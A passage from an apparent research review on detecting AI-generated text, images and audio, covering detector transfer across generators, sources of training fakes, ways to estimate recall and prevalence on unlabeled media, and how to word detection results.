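The same detectors also struggled with text from a new model. OpenAI released GPT 5.4 on 5 March 2026. Soon afterwards, Ren and colleagues had it rewrite 100 human-written abstracts with no attempt to avoid detection, and Pangram rated only 34% of the results as AI-written or AI-assisted. Because the sample was small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 44%.

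Around the same time, Pangram's maker reported 99.5% recall on GPT 5.4. Ren and colleagues do not know why the results differ, but suggest that the cause may be text length or their own prompt and subject matter. Pangram did much better on their abstracts after an update in May. Ordinary retraining can therefore catch up with a new model, but in this case it took about two months.

The team repeated the comparison on RAID, a public benchmark of more than six million human and AI texts. The table shows the share of AI texts each detector caught when the ordinary detector had trained on texts from a different language model.

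| Ordinary detector trained on | Tested on | Ordinary detector | Adapting detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-chat | MPT | 41% | 97% |
| MPT | MPT-chat | 42% | 99% |
| Llama-chat | GPT-2 | 55% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | Llama-chat | 74% | 99% |
| MPT-chat | Llama-chat | 97% | 99% |

The adapting detector wrongly flagged between 3% and 13% of the human texts in these tests. It had no advantage when training and test text came from the same model: the ordinary detector caught at least 99% of AI texts, and the adapting one caught 97% to 99%. The ordinary detector was also slightly better on most of the simple alterations that RAID applies to AI text. On one kind of alteration, though, the ordinary detector caught an average of 60% of AI texts, and as few as 10% in some training runs, while the adapting detector caught all of them.

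Detectors transferred best between models with similar writing, such as those in the Gemini family, much as image detectors transfer well between relatives of Stable Diffusion. Adaptation also has to continue as new models appear. Another adaptation method did well on the language model whose text was in its pool, but poorly on models whose text was not.

The reversed method's main weakness appeared when the kind of text changed. RAID sorts its texts into kinds such as news, recipes and reviews, and Ren and colleagues trained on one kind and tested on another. Both detectors caught at least 98% of the AI texts, but partly because they flagged many of the human ones too. When trained on scientific abstracts and tested on news, the ordinary detector accepted only 13% of the human texts and the adapting detector only 14%. When trained on news and tested on recipes, the ordinary detector accepted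 10% and the adapting detector 65%.

The setup helps explain the failure on news. The human texts, both labeled and in the pool, were abstracts, while the AI texts in the pool were news. The detector could satisfy the rule by learning to tell abstracts from news.

Human writing also changes over time, and verified human text from after 2022 is hard to get because any recent text may be AI-written. To measure the effect, the team imagined that language models had spread in 2010, trained detectors on human abstracts from that year, and tested them on later ones. The ordinary detector accepted 85.9% of human sentences from 2010 but only 73.4% of those from 2020. A widely used method for estimating the share of AI text in a collection gave 15.1% for human sentences from 2020, when the true share was close to zero.

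For this problem, Ren and colleagues made AI text the labeled class because they could generate as much as they needed in the style of any year. Their detector accepted 90.2% of human sentences from 2010 and 89.8% from 2020, though it caught less AI text than the ordinary detector. The better class to label is therefore the one that changes less. Ren and colleagues did not test what happens when both classes change at once, as they do in practice.

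### Photographs and recordings

Genuine photographs probably change faster than scientific prose. New phones process pictures differently, platforms change their compression, and people apply new filters. A method that looks for whatever the labeled genuine items lack will mistake these changes for evidence of a generator.

Gabetni and colleagues tested the reversed approach on images. They started with 1,000 labeled photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures sorted by subject, then made pools of 14,000 images, half from ImageNet and half from another source. The table shows how well their method separated the two halves, where guessing would score 50%.

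| Other half of the pool | AUROC |
|---|---|
| AI-generated pictures of the same subjects | 99.4% |
| Photographs with artificial damage, such as noise or blur | 99.7% |
| Paintings, sketches and similar renderings of the same subjects | 97.3% |
| New genuine photographs, collected in the same way as the originals | 96.4% |

The method detected generated pictures very well (first row), but it detected damaged photographs just as well and new genuine ones nearly as well. The generated pictures came from GenImage, where differences in file format and size may have helped. A threshold that flagged 95% of the new photographs flagged only 17% of the original ones. Gabetni and colleagues wanted to detect any change in the data, so this is a success for them, but the flags on damaged and new photographs would be false alarms for someone who wants to find fakes.

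Their transfer tests suggest that these false alarms would be hard to avoid. After training on a pool with the new genuine photographs but no AI images, the detector still separated AI images from the original photographs with an AUROC of 91.0%. After training on AI images, it separated the new photographs from the originals with an AUROC of 89.7%. A detector that learned to flag the fakes in a mixed pool would therefore probably flag many recent photographs too.

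The remedy is to use labeled photographs taken with the same cameras and processed the same way as those in the pool. A social network can do part of this by running photographs of known origin through its own compression, but it can't reproduce everything people did to their pictures before uploading them. Phone software that erases objects or fills in backgrounds creates a harder problem, because it makes some ordinary photographs partly synthetic, and the detector's builder has to decide how to label them.

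Neither Ren and colleagues nor Gabetni and colleagues tested speech, but the same difficulty probably arises there, because microphones, telephone networks and noise suppression all alter genuine recordings. Changes made after recording can mislead a speech detector, as when the commercial speech detector raised more false alarms on genuine clips with the PerTh watermark.

Test-time adaptation in general has had mixed results on faked faces. *Generalize Your Face Forgery Detectors* (2024) found existing adaptation methods unstable and sometimes harmful, because the traces of forgery differ so much between datasets. The method in *Iterative Collaborative Source-free Adaptation for Unseen Face Forgery Detection* (2026) raised the average AUROC for all five network designs tested. Both studies concern unfamiliar kinds of forgery and provide no evidence about forgers who respond to the detector.

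Adaptation should help most when a pool contains many similar fakes, as it could if they came from a popular image app. Many of the fakes that people use as evidence don't come with similar examples. A pool might contain no other fake like the WildAIGC-Bench photograph with two parked vehicles edited out, and an examiner with a single disputed recording has no pool.

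## Where else can examples of unmarked media come from?

An examiner with a single disputed file has to rely on what the detector learned from the fakes its builder could train on. The builder can label all the output of any generator they use, whether or not it adds marks, because they know the files are synthetic. They are limited to labeled examples from compliant generators only if they rely on files made by other people. They still can't get labeled examples this way from generators they can't use, such as a fine-tune on a stranger's computer.

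### Running the generators oneself

A builder who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the software that adds marks. Park and Owens (2024), in *Community Forensics*, did this on a large scale with models from Hugging Face. They took text-to-image models in order of popularity and used a common programming library to run 4,763 of them the same way, making about 400 images with each. Most were variations on Stable Diffusion. They added 19 hand-picked models with more varied designs and made about 41,000 images with each. They kept another 21 generators for testing, 11 of them commercial, bringing the total to 4,803.

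They then trained detectors on images from 3 to 3,333 of the downloaded models, keeping the total at 100,000 generated images. Performance rose steadily with the number of models and began to flatten after about 1,000. The gains were largest on generator types absent from the training set.

In a second experiment, training on images from 1,000 random models worked better than training on images from the 10 most popular ones at every training-set size. Results levelled off at around 27,000 images, where 27 images from each of 1,000 models were more useful than 2,700 from each of 10. Differences in model design also helped. The 19 hand-picked models supplied fewer than half as many images as the 4,763 downloaded ones but were about as useful for detecting commercial generators, and combining the two sets worked better than using either alone.

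On the 21 held-out generators, the best detector was 89.2% accurate, compared with 81.8% for one trained on GenImage's eight generators. Park and Owens consider the error rates still too high for many critical uses. The same detector caught only 7.5% of Ali's GPT-Image-2 pictures, so varied training data did not guarantee a good threshold.

The experiments are most encouraging for private fine-tunes, because many of the downloaded models are fine-tunes of Stable Diffusion and a private one probably resembles some of them. The experiments are weaker evidence about a company's closed model with an unknown design.

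Dataset builders can collect images from closed models by using them as customers. *OpenFake* (Livernoche, Arodi and colleagues, 2025) combines images from open models with images from closed ones such as GPT Image 1, Imagen, Midjourney and Grok. Its three million real images came from the web, mostly from before 2022. A model wrote a detailed caption for each, and the generators made 963,000 images from these captions, so the real and synthetic images show similar subjects.

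The team trained the same classifier design, SwinV2, on three datasets and tested each version on images posted on X, Reddit and Bluesky around the 2025 Canadian election.

| Training set | Fakes caught, of 163 | Genuine images wrongly flagged, of 1,057 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFake | 86.5% | 2.4% |
| GenImage | 4.3% | 0.2% |
| Semi-Truths, mostly AI-edited photographs | 90.8% | 78.0% |

The GenImage version had an AUROC of 55.7%, so no threshold would have made it useful. Since the design was the same each time, the difference came from the training data.

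The team made the test easier by discarding images they were uncertain about after checking each one by hand, using reverse image search and the text of the post. This probably explains part of the gap between 86.5% and the 16–38% recall of forensic detectors on WildAIGC-Bench, where fact-checkers' evidence identified the fakes. A later detector from the same project, described in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025), was trained on more than five million images. It caught 77.9% of the same 163 fakes, so recall did not rise with the additional images, though the detector's design was also different.

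OpenFake's detector caught at least 96.8% of the images from each of five held-out generators, including Recraft v2, but only 70.1% from Recraft v3. A detector that works well on one version of a company's model may therefore work less well on the next.

The same approach works for other media. *SynthForensics* (2026) used eight open-source video generators, and *Towards Real-World Deepfake Detection* (2025) used nine commercial websites to make more than 60,000 fake face images and 1,000 videos. Some companies' terms limit what detector builders can do with the generated media. Several of OpenFake's closed sources have "non-compete" clauses, so Livernoche and colleagues released those images under a non-commercial licence.

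The website OpenFake Arena could draw on more generators by asking the public for fakes. A visitor receives a caption, makes a matching image with any tool, and earns a point if the detector classifies it as real. The site then adds the image to its collection. This could bring in output from private generators if their owners took part. However, a visitor could also earn the point by uploading a real photograph, so the team has to review submissions.

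### Copying photographs with a generator

Fakes that a builder makes can still differ from genuine photographs in subject, size or file format, and a detector may learn those differences instead. B-Free, a method from Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024), in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, avoids this by turning each photograph into several fakes of itself:

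1. The team took 51,517 photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes with labeled objects.
2. They put each one through a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that normally fills in a masked part of a picture. With an empty mask, it regenerates the picture with the same content.
3. They made two more versions in which the model replaced one object, first with another of the same kind and then with something different.
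4. They copied each of these three fakes and put the original pixels back around the main object. These copies imitate a photograph in which AI changed only one part, and they bring the total to six fakes per photograph.
5. They trained a detector built on DINOv2 with equal numbers of genuine and fake images, without shrinking the images, because shrinking can erase faint traces.

The table shows how the choice of training fakes affected average results on ten test sets. Each of the last three rows adds to the row above it.

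| Fakes in the training set | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New pictures generated from the photographs' captions | 93.5% | 61.9% |
| Photographs regenerated with an empty mask | 94.7% | 81.4% |
| plus objects replaced by the same kind | 98.0% | 92.2% |
| plus objects replaced by a different kind | 99.0% | 95.2% |
| plus scaling, noise and similar changes | 99.3% | 96.4% |

From the first row to the second, AUROC hardly changed but balanced accuracy rose by almost 20 points. The detector trained on captions already ranked most fakes above most photographs, but its standard threshold was in the wrong place. Training on closely matched pairs corrected this without any labels from the test generators, so such pairs are useful to a builder who has no labeled unmarked media. They also avoid the watermark shortcut if the builder leaves out the watermarking code.

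Park and Owens found that matching subjects, by taking the genuine images from the collection that had supplied the captions, made little difference. This is compatible with B-Free's result, because B-Free matches individual pictures closely and uses one generator, while Park and Owens had millions of images from thousands of generators. That much variety may leave few accidental differences for a detector to learn.

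B-Free's weakness is that it relies on a single generator. Guillaro and colleagues expect the detector to fail on a future generator that makes images in a completely different way.

### Steering a generator towards the detector's mistakes

A generator run with ordinary settings produces only some of the images it could. PROBE, a method from Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Detectors Fail*, looks for the ones that the current detector misses, much as someone trying to avoid detection would. It adds a small set of adjustable parameters to Stable Diffusion and tunes them to minimise

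−log(1 − p) + λ × d,

where p is the detector's estimated probability that an image is fake. The first term falls as the detector becomes surer that the image is genuine. The second term, d, measures how far the image has moved from what the original generator would have made from the same prompt and starting noise. Without it, the generator could fool the detector with nonsense. The number λ sets the balance between the two. The team then retrained the detector on genuine images, ordinary generated images and the new difficult ones.

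The paper's headline gain of 4.6 percentage points is over B-Free. Across seven benchmarks, PROBE averaged 93.9% balanced accuracy and B-Free averaged 89.3%. Compared with the same detector without PROBE, the gain was 6.5 points for a design based on DINOv2 and 14.6 points for ResNet-50, an older design.

Only part of this improvement came from having more images. On five of the benchmarks, adding ordinary images from the same generator raised the ResNet detector's accuracy from 62.9% to 67.5%, while adding steered images raised it to 76.0%. The second and third rounds of steering added only 1.3 and 0.7 points.

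PROBE also improved detection of generators with quite different designs, but accuracy on one set of images from FLUX, Black Forest Labs' model, was only 66.8%. In *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026), Xu, Zhou and colleagues later tested several detectors on 24 sets of images. The table gives each detector's average balanced accuracy at its published threshold.

| Detector | Standard benchmarks | Mostly web and social media images | Newest generators |
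|---|---|---|---|
| B-Free | 90.0% | 79.6% | 63.6% |
| PROBE, with DINOv2 | 92.2% | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues' linear layer on DINOv3 | 92.9% | 92.2% | 78.9% |

B-Free and the DINOv2 version of PROBE both make their fakes with Stable Diffusion 2.1, and both lost over 20 points on the newest generators. PROBE's AUROC on those generators was 79.6%, so a better threshold would recover only part of the loss. Steering can produce more varied fakes from one generator, but the newest generators may leave different traces. The detector built on a more recent image model held up better, although its training fakes came from the older Stable Diffusion 1.4.

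### Learning only what genuine media looks like

A detector that models genuine media and flags whatever departs from it needs no fakes at all. Zisman and Shaham (2026), in *RealStats*, treat this as a statistical test. They add slight noise to an image and measure how much a large image model's numerical description of it changes. After doing the same for a reference set of genuine photographs, they compute

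p = 2 × min(F, 1 − F),

where F is the share of reference photographs with a value no higher than the image's. If the image's value is above 99% of them, p is 0.02. They repeat this with several image models and amounts of noise, select measurements that are roughly independent of one another, and combine the results into a single p-value.

The formula counts unusually high and unusually low values equally because generated images can score above or below genuine ones. On one measure that earlier detectors used, genuine images scored higher than images from one generator and lower than images from another.

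A cut-off of 0.05 would flag one genuine photograph in twenty if the photographs being tested come from the same population as the reference set. If one image in ten were fake, nearly a third of the flagged images would be genuine, even if the test caught every fake. Photographs from a new phone that differ from the reference set would raise that share.

Realistic fakes cause the opposite error. Dhakal, Khanal and colleagues (2026), in *SimLBR*, argue that photorealistic fakes often fall within the region that genuine images occupy. Published results support this. Xu and colleagues tested three methods that need no training on fakes, which averaged AUROCs of 56.8% (RIGID), 63.3% (CLIDE) and 70.8% (AEROBLADE) over the 24 sets. Sonoda and Srinivasan (2026), in *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection*, report improving AUROC on OpenFake by nearly 10% over earlier methods of this kind.

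Dhakal and colleagues use fakes from a single generator to mark the boundary around genuine media. They blend a photograph's numerical description with a smaller share of a fake's and train the detector to classify the mixture as fake. This raised accuracy on Chameleon by up to 25 points. *Beyond Artifacts* (2025) also trains on samples that differ slightly from genuine images. Both methods try to tighten the boundary around genuine media, so their success depends on how well the near-genuine samples imitate realistic fakes.

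SaySee, the detector Xu and colleagues propose, had the best average of the methods they tested. It uses a model trained to match images with text. The simplest version subtracts the model's numerical description of the words "a real image" from its description of "an AI-generated image", then scores a picture by how far its own description lies in that direction. This version reached an average AUROC of 95.7% with the Perception Encoder, but only 55.7% with the older CLIP model.

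Real paintings and 3D renders also scored high, probably because many AI pictures on the web look like them. The full version therefore averages the direction over 50 combinations of picture type and subject, comparing, for example, an AI-generated painting of an animal with one by a human artist. It also subtracts the effect of file format, which the team measured by saving the same genuine photographs in many sizes and formats.

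SaySee averaged 98.2% AUROC over the 24 sets, compared with 95.2% for a linear classifier trained on the same image model's features with fakes from Stable Diffusion 1.4. SaySee's balanced accuracy on the newest generators was 87.5%. However, it still depends on labeled fakes indirectly. Xu and colleagues set its threshold with 5,000 generated images and 5,000 genuine ones. They also suggest, as Zhou and colleagues did, that the newer image models were pretrained on more AI pictures. If so, the labels came from people who wrote "AI-generated" in captions on the web.

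Those captions may cover many generators that never add marks, but they come from people willing to say that a picture is AI-made. The 24 sets don't include WildAIGC-Bench, so nobody yet knows how SaySee would do on fakes that fact-checkers had to investigate.

### Photographs that cameras have signed

Methods that model genuine media need recent photographs of known origin. Cameras that sign each picture as they take it can supply them. Leica began selling one in 2023, and Google's Pixel 10 phones have signed their pictures since 2025. The C2PA format can record details of the capture device, so a detector's builder could sort signed pictures by camera model.

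Kherraz (2025), in *On-Device Watermarking*, proposes a signing chip directly behind the camera sensor and argues that regulating a few manufacturers would be easier than regulating every AI model. But an edited picture no longer matches its original signature, so someone has to compare it with the original. A unique key in each camera could also let a hostile government link a journalist's pictures to one another. Giving many cameras the same key would protect privacy, but one stolen key would then cast doubt on pictures from all of them. Kherraz prefers to give each chip a set of keys to choose from at random.

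Signed photos give a detector builder a biased sample of genuine media. Owners of signing cameras may be professionals or people who buy new, expensive phones, and photographers worried about their privacy may switch signing off.

Suppose a pool contains 2,000 fakes and 8,000 photographs, and 1,000 of the photographs come from phones that sign their pictures and give them a distinctive look. Ren and colleagues' rule requires a detector to accept as little as possible beyond the labeled examples. If only the signed photographs are labeled, the detector would accept those 1,000 and flag everything else, including 7,000 genuine photographs. A builder would need labeled photographs from the other phones too.

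Signed photographs also tend to be files that no platform has compressed, so the builder should compress them before training. A signature proves only that a camera took the picture, so a fake photographed on a screen with a signing camera would also be signed.

### Small sets from fact-checkers and new releases

Fact-checkers can identify fakes from generators that detector builders can't use, because the evidence they use doesn't depend on knowing the tool. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) collected political deepfakes that had circulated on social platforms, and WildAIGC-Bench is a similar set. Such sets are small because someone has to investigate every picture. They are also biased towards fakes that attracted attention and left evidence.

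Examples from a popular new generator arrive much faster. Ali gathered 2,000 GPT-Image-2 pictures in the model's first week, and a customer could generate as many directly. In principle, a small set can be enough to train a detector. *Detecting AI-Generated Images via Distributional Deviations from Real Images* (2026) adapted CLIP with very few images and reached 98.2% average accuracy on GenImage, but detecting fakes from unknown sources is much harder than GenImage.

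Small sets may be more useful for setting thresholds, since several detectors ranked fakes well but had badly placed thresholds. Setting a threshold requires examples like the ones the detector will face, but Guillaro and colleagues warn that a builder can't count on having any from the generator in question.

A few fact-checked images also have little influence in a large training set. If a private generator made half of all fakes but supplied 1% of the labeled ones, Mansouri and Ben-David's result implies that the builder would need about 50 times as many labeled fakes as it would with a random sample. Collecting more images from that generator would help far more than enlarging the whole set.

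### Samples and detectors from the makers

A company that runs a closed model can make the same picture with and without its watermark. Outsiders need such pairs to remove the watermark shortcut completely. Sharing them would take the company little computing time, but it could help people learn to forge or remove the watermark. Restricting the pairs to vetted laboratories would reduce that risk.

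Companies that make generators could instead offer forensic detectors for their own output, an optional measure in the EU's Code of Practice, but these would not recognise another company's pictures. Samples and detectors are both available only if the maker agrees to provide them, and a company that refuses to add marks has little reason to supply samples.

### Which routes reach private generators

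A detector builder cannot sample a private generator directly without its owner's help. The builder has to rely on the generator's resemblance to known ones, on someone else identifying its output, or on comparing unlabeled media with genuine media.

| Route | Main cost | What it assumes | Does it reach private, closed, unmarked generators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running open models | Computing time, repeated as new models appear | Unknown generators resemble public ones | Mainly private fine-tunes of public models |
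| Using closed services as a customer | Fees and restrictive terms | The service accepts outside users | No, but it reaches unmarked public services |
| Copying photographs (B-Free) | Six generated images per photograph | Other generators share the copying model's traces | Only if they are similar, and results on new generators are weak |
| Steering a generator (PROBE) | Tuning a generator and retraining the detector | One generator's difficult images resemble those of others | Somewhat better than copying, but still weak on new generators |
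| Modelling genuine media only | A large, current set of genuine media | Fakes look different and genuine media change slowly | In principle, but current methods detect poorly |
| Using text descriptions (SaySee) | Little, once a suitable image model exists | The image model has learned what AI pictures look like | Possibly, but nobody has tested it on known private generators |
| Camera-signed photographs with an unlabeled pool | Gathering pictures from many devices | Signed photographs represent all genuine ones | Yes, if the pool has enough similar fakes |
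| Fact-checkers' findings | An investigation of each file | Investigated fakes resemble the rest | Yes, but with few and unrepresentative examples |
| Samples or detectors from makers | The maker's cooperation | The maker has a reason to help | No, unless the owner agrees |

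## How can errors be measured on media that nobody has labeled?

Whatever examples a detector learns from, its builder still has to find out how often it is wrong about unmarked media. Held-back marked files give only recall on marked media. Write M for that figure and, as before, c for the label frequency and r for recall on unmarked media. Then

overall recall = c × M + (1 − c) × r.

Suppose half of all synthetic items carry a readable mark and the detector flags 98% of those. The marked half contributes 49 percentage points to overall recall and the unmarked half contributes anything from 0 to 50, so overall recall is between 49% and 99%. Testing more marked items would make the 98% estimate more precise but would not narrow this range.

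The range matters to anyone who acts on the detector's flags. Suppose a pool of 100,000 items includes 5,000 synthetic ones, and a mark reader has already caught the 2,500 that carry marks. The detector checks the other 97,500 and wrongly flags 0.5% of the 95,000 genuine ones.

| Recall on unmarked media | Fakes flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 250 | 475 | 34% |
| 98% | 2,450 | 475 | 84% |

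The number of flags does not show which row applies. A detector that catches 10% of the 2,500 unmarked fakes in this pool produces 725 flags, but so would one that catches 98% if the pool had only 244.

### How much online media is synthetic?

Estimates of how much online media is synthetic inherit this ambiguity, because most of them start from the share of files that a detector flags. Write q for that share, R for recall, F for the false positive rate and π for the class prior. Then q = πR + (1 − π)F, and solving for π gives

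π = (q − F) / (R − F).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In the example, q is 725 out of 97,500, or 0.74%. A builder who used the 98% recall from marked media would estimate 244 unmarked fakes, when there are actually 2,500.

Researchers can often measure F on material that is older than the generators, but R is much harder to measure. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports false positive rates from essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT, but no miss rates, because nobody knew which later applicants had used AI. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) estimates how many scientific papers language models had written by assuming that the detector missed nothing. This sets R to 1, which gives the smallest π that fits the data, so the estimate is best read as a minimum. No correction can help if a detector flags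 nothing, a point that *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes about automated checks on AI agents.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, took the most care over both error rates. They ran detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and measured false positives on pages from before 2022. They had set their main detector's threshold to flag 1% of human text in benchmark collections, but it flagged 4.5% of the pre-2022 pages in English only and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language.

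Web pages have no labels, so recall had to be measured on public collections of labeled AI text. The detector's recall on English text ranged from 66% to 100% depending on the collection. One collection came from the same source as the detector's training data. Including it would have raised measured recall on fully AI-written English text from 72.5% to 89.9%, and made the estimated share of AI pages about 20% too low.

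Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, with a 95% interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. The interval is narrow partly because they assumed that recall on web pages stays close to its benchmark value. They explain that they made this assumption because the data can't separate a change in recall from a change in prevalence.

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) ran the same detector on 10,000 English pages from July 2026 and flagged 10%, whereas Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8% for English pages. The two studies used different thresholds and rules about which pages to include, and Pew did not correct for misses. At Pew's threshold, the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. With q at 10% and F at 1%, the formula gives 13% if the detector caught 72.5% of the AI pages,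 and 33% if it caught 28%. Pew compared the detector with a commercial one from the same company but did not estimate the first detector's recall.

Agreement between two detectors is a poor substitute for labels if both miss the same things. On the RAID benchmark, Visokay and colleagues found that a company's newer commercial detector caught 96% of the AI texts that its open detector had caught, but only 64% of those it had missed. Someone who tested the newer detector only on texts the open one had flagged would estimate its recall at 96%. The open detector caught 72% of the AI texts, so the newer one's true recall works out at about 87%.

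Trends over time have the same problem. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) collected 10,866 AI images posted on X between 2023 and 2025 and matched them with genuine pictures from misleading posts. The labels came largely from Community Notes, the corrections that X's users write. The recall of the RINE detector fell from 75% in early 2023 to 39% in late 2025, while its false positive rate hardly changed. The number of AI images could therefore have almost doubled without RINE correctly flagging any more of them. The labels are imperfect too, since some notes cite an AI assistant's opinion as evidence.

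False alarms can make an estimate too high. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) used a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, to find AI images, and checked it on 340 pictures, half of them AI-made. Misses were 16.5% of all the pictures and false alarms 5.2%, so the model missed a third of the AI images and flagged about 10% of the genuine ones. At these rates, if 5% of a campaign's images were AI-made, the model would flag about 13%.

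Counting watermarks avoids most false alarms. Susser and colleagues suggest using watermarks to measure how much AI material a platform carries, much as epidemiologists test wastewater for disease. Such a count misses material from generators that don't add watermarks, and it rises whenever a company starts adding them, even if the amount of AI material hasn't changed. On X, it would have shown GPT-Image-2 pictures appearing around 25 April 2026, although people had already been posting them for days.

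### Tests that narrow the range

Most tests measure only part of a detector's error on unmarked media. The table sets out a protocol that combines them.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Report recall for each family of generators, and separately for makers that mark and makers that don't | Whether a good average hides families that the detector misses | Recall on generators that the tester can't use |
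| Score the same item with and without its mark | Whether the detector relies on the mark | Recall on generators that never add one |
| Upload items to social platforms, download them and score them again | How much recall compression and resizing cost | The effect of deliberate evasion |
| Score output from generators that came out after training, with the threshold fixed | How quickly recall falls as generators change | Recall on private generators or on the next release |
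| Reset the threshold on recent genuine media | The current false positive rate | How many fakes the new threshold misses |
| Check a random sample of unmarked items by hand | Recall and prevalence in the pool itself | Fakes that convince the checkers |

Published evaluations do some of these, though none seems to split a detector's recall by whether the generator's maker adds marks. The upload test by Rijsbosch and colleagues shows why that split matters, since platforms labeled all seven uploads from Gemini but only two of seven from Luma and one of seven from Kling. A tester should also keep related generators together, because success on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is weak evidence about unfamiliar generators if the detector trained on version 1.4.

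Outside testers can score paired copies, like the speech clips Müller and Debus made, only for generators they can run without the mark.

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) offers a clue about the effect of platform processing. A combination of five detectors misjudged 106 of 2,000 images, and those were more compressed than the rest, with a median of 0.26 bytes per pixel against 0.36. *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2025) collected 10,000 real and generated images from four social platforms, so a platform had already processed every image. Such a set shows how well a detector does on processed images, but a tester who uploads files of known origin can also compare its scores before and after processing.

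The best test of how a detector ages keeps the detector fixed. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) took detectors trained on art from Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion 2.1 and tested them on art from the later Stable Diffusion 3.5, without retraining them or changing their thresholds. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) covers more generators. One detector's AUROC was 91.5% across all 33 and 85.6% on the 14 released after December 2024, while the paper's own method fell from 96.1% to 93.4%. The cut-off date matters because the team chose between versions of each detector using an image collection released that month. But AUROC would not reveal a badly placed threshold like the one Ali found.

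Resetting the threshold is the easiest of these tests because it requires only genuine media. It can also matter as much as recall. If the false positive rate in the pool of 100,000 were 4.5% instead of 0.5%, there would be 4,275 false alarms, and even a detector with 98% recall on unmarked media would have a precision of only 36%.

A builder can then report a range. Suppose a detector catches 80% of fakes that have lost their marks and 30% of fakes from generators that never add marks. Nobody knows the proportions in which the two kinds circulate, so r is somewhere between 30% and 80%. In the example pool, precision would be between 61% and 81%.

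### Checking a sample by hand

Of the tests in the table, only a hand audit measures r in the pool where people will use the detector. A small random sample contains too few fakes to measure it precisely. Of 1,000 unmarked files from the example pool, about 26 would be fake, and a detector with 10% recall would flag two or three of them. If it flagged three, its true recall could plausibly be from 4% to 29%.

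A better plan is to check all 725 flagged files and a random 2,000 of the 96,775 unflagged ones. The flagged files contain 250 fakes. The unflagged sample should contain about 46 fakes, each representing about 48 unflagged files, which implies that the detector missed roughly 2,250 fakes, give or take 640. Its recall is then between 8% and 13%.

Human checking works only if the checkers can recognise a fake. If they spotted only half of the fakes a detector missed, a detector with 10% recall would appear to have 18%, and one that misses the same convincing fakes as people would look better than it is. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people averaged 54% accuracy on 120 difficult images, where guessing would score 50%. Experience helps but does not remove the problem. The three researchers who annotated posts for Rijsbosch and colleagues reached only moderate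 to substantial agreement before discussing their differences, and left 14 of 500 posts as unclear.

Checkers can distort an audit even more by calling genuine files fake, because nearly all the unflagged files are genuine. If they made this mistake on 1% of the genuine files, they would add about 20 false cases to the 46 real ones. Crowds can make it far more often. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) studied a Reddit forum where people guess whether posts are AI-made. The forum's users caught 80% of the AI posts but also called 55 of the 166 genuine posts AI. At that rate, an audit of 2,000 unflagged files would produce about 650 false cases.

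Auditors should therefore rely on evidence other than appearance, as the reviewers for WildAIGC-Bench did. Many files will have no such evidence, so auditors can count these as all genuine, then as all fake, and report both results. If the 2,000 unflagged files included 46 confirmed fakes and 40 unresolved cases, recall would be between 6% and 10%, before allowing for sampling error.

### How to word a result

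Finding no mark in a file is weak evidence that the file isn't synthetic. In the example pool, 5% of all files are synthetic, as are 2.6% of the files without a mark. If a detector with 10% recall then fails to flag an unmarked file, the chance that the file is synthetic drops only to 2.3%. With 98% recall, it would drop to 0.05%.

The remaining risk is much greater for files that people already doubt. Suppose a newsroom receives 100 disputed pictures, 50 of them fake, and half of the fakes have marks. A mark reader finds those 25, which leaves 75 pictures, a third of them fake. Among the pictures that the weak detector then passes, 31% are still fake, so a label such as "genuine" or "likely authentic" would be wrong for nearly one in three.

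"No mark found" is accurate if the message also says that the file may still be AI-generated and lists the marks the tool can read. A forensic detector's "not flagged" result should come with the range for its recall on unmarked media and the kinds of generator it was tested on. Susser and colleagues warn that casual readers may assume unflagged posts are real, and that a professor told that an essay has a 68% likelihood of containing AI text may conclude too quickly that the student cheated.

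The chance that a file is synthetic depends on the class prior, as precision does, so a score of 0.98 does not mean a 98% chance. With r at 10%, two out of three flagged files in the example pool are genuine, so "possibly AI-generated" would be a fairer label than "AI-generated".

### How much error is acceptable?

Even with a false positive rate of 0.5%, a social platform that checks a million genuine posts a day would mislabel 5,000 of them. Platforms can limit the harm by making labels easy to correct. YouTube lets creators remove labels that its internal detection system applied, but not those based on more reliable signals.

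Another option is to pool results across each creator's posts instead of judging posts one at a time. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026) describes a detector that a company ran on millions of posts a day. The company pooled the results for each creator and showed fewer posts from accounts that posted a lot of AI material. Pooling helps if the errors are independent. With a false positive rate of 5%, the chance of wrongly flagging at least 10 of a creator's 20 genuine posts is then below one in ten million. But a photographer who always uses the same unusual filter may trigger the same mistake every time. Visokay and colleagues found that false positives on the web tended to cluster in this way, with many coming from the same sites.

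Journalists can tolerate more false alarms if they treat a flag only as a reason to investigate. Publishing the flag is riskier. In October 2026, days after the winner of the Caine Prize for African Writing was announced, a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of the winning story as AI-generated. The prize's organizers put the story under review. The author denies using AI, and Visokay and colleagues, who describe the case, knew of no conclusive finding. A detector's average precision does little to settle whether this author used AI, which depends on evidence such as drafts. A newsroom also can't assume that an unflagged picture is real, because weak detectors miss many fakes.

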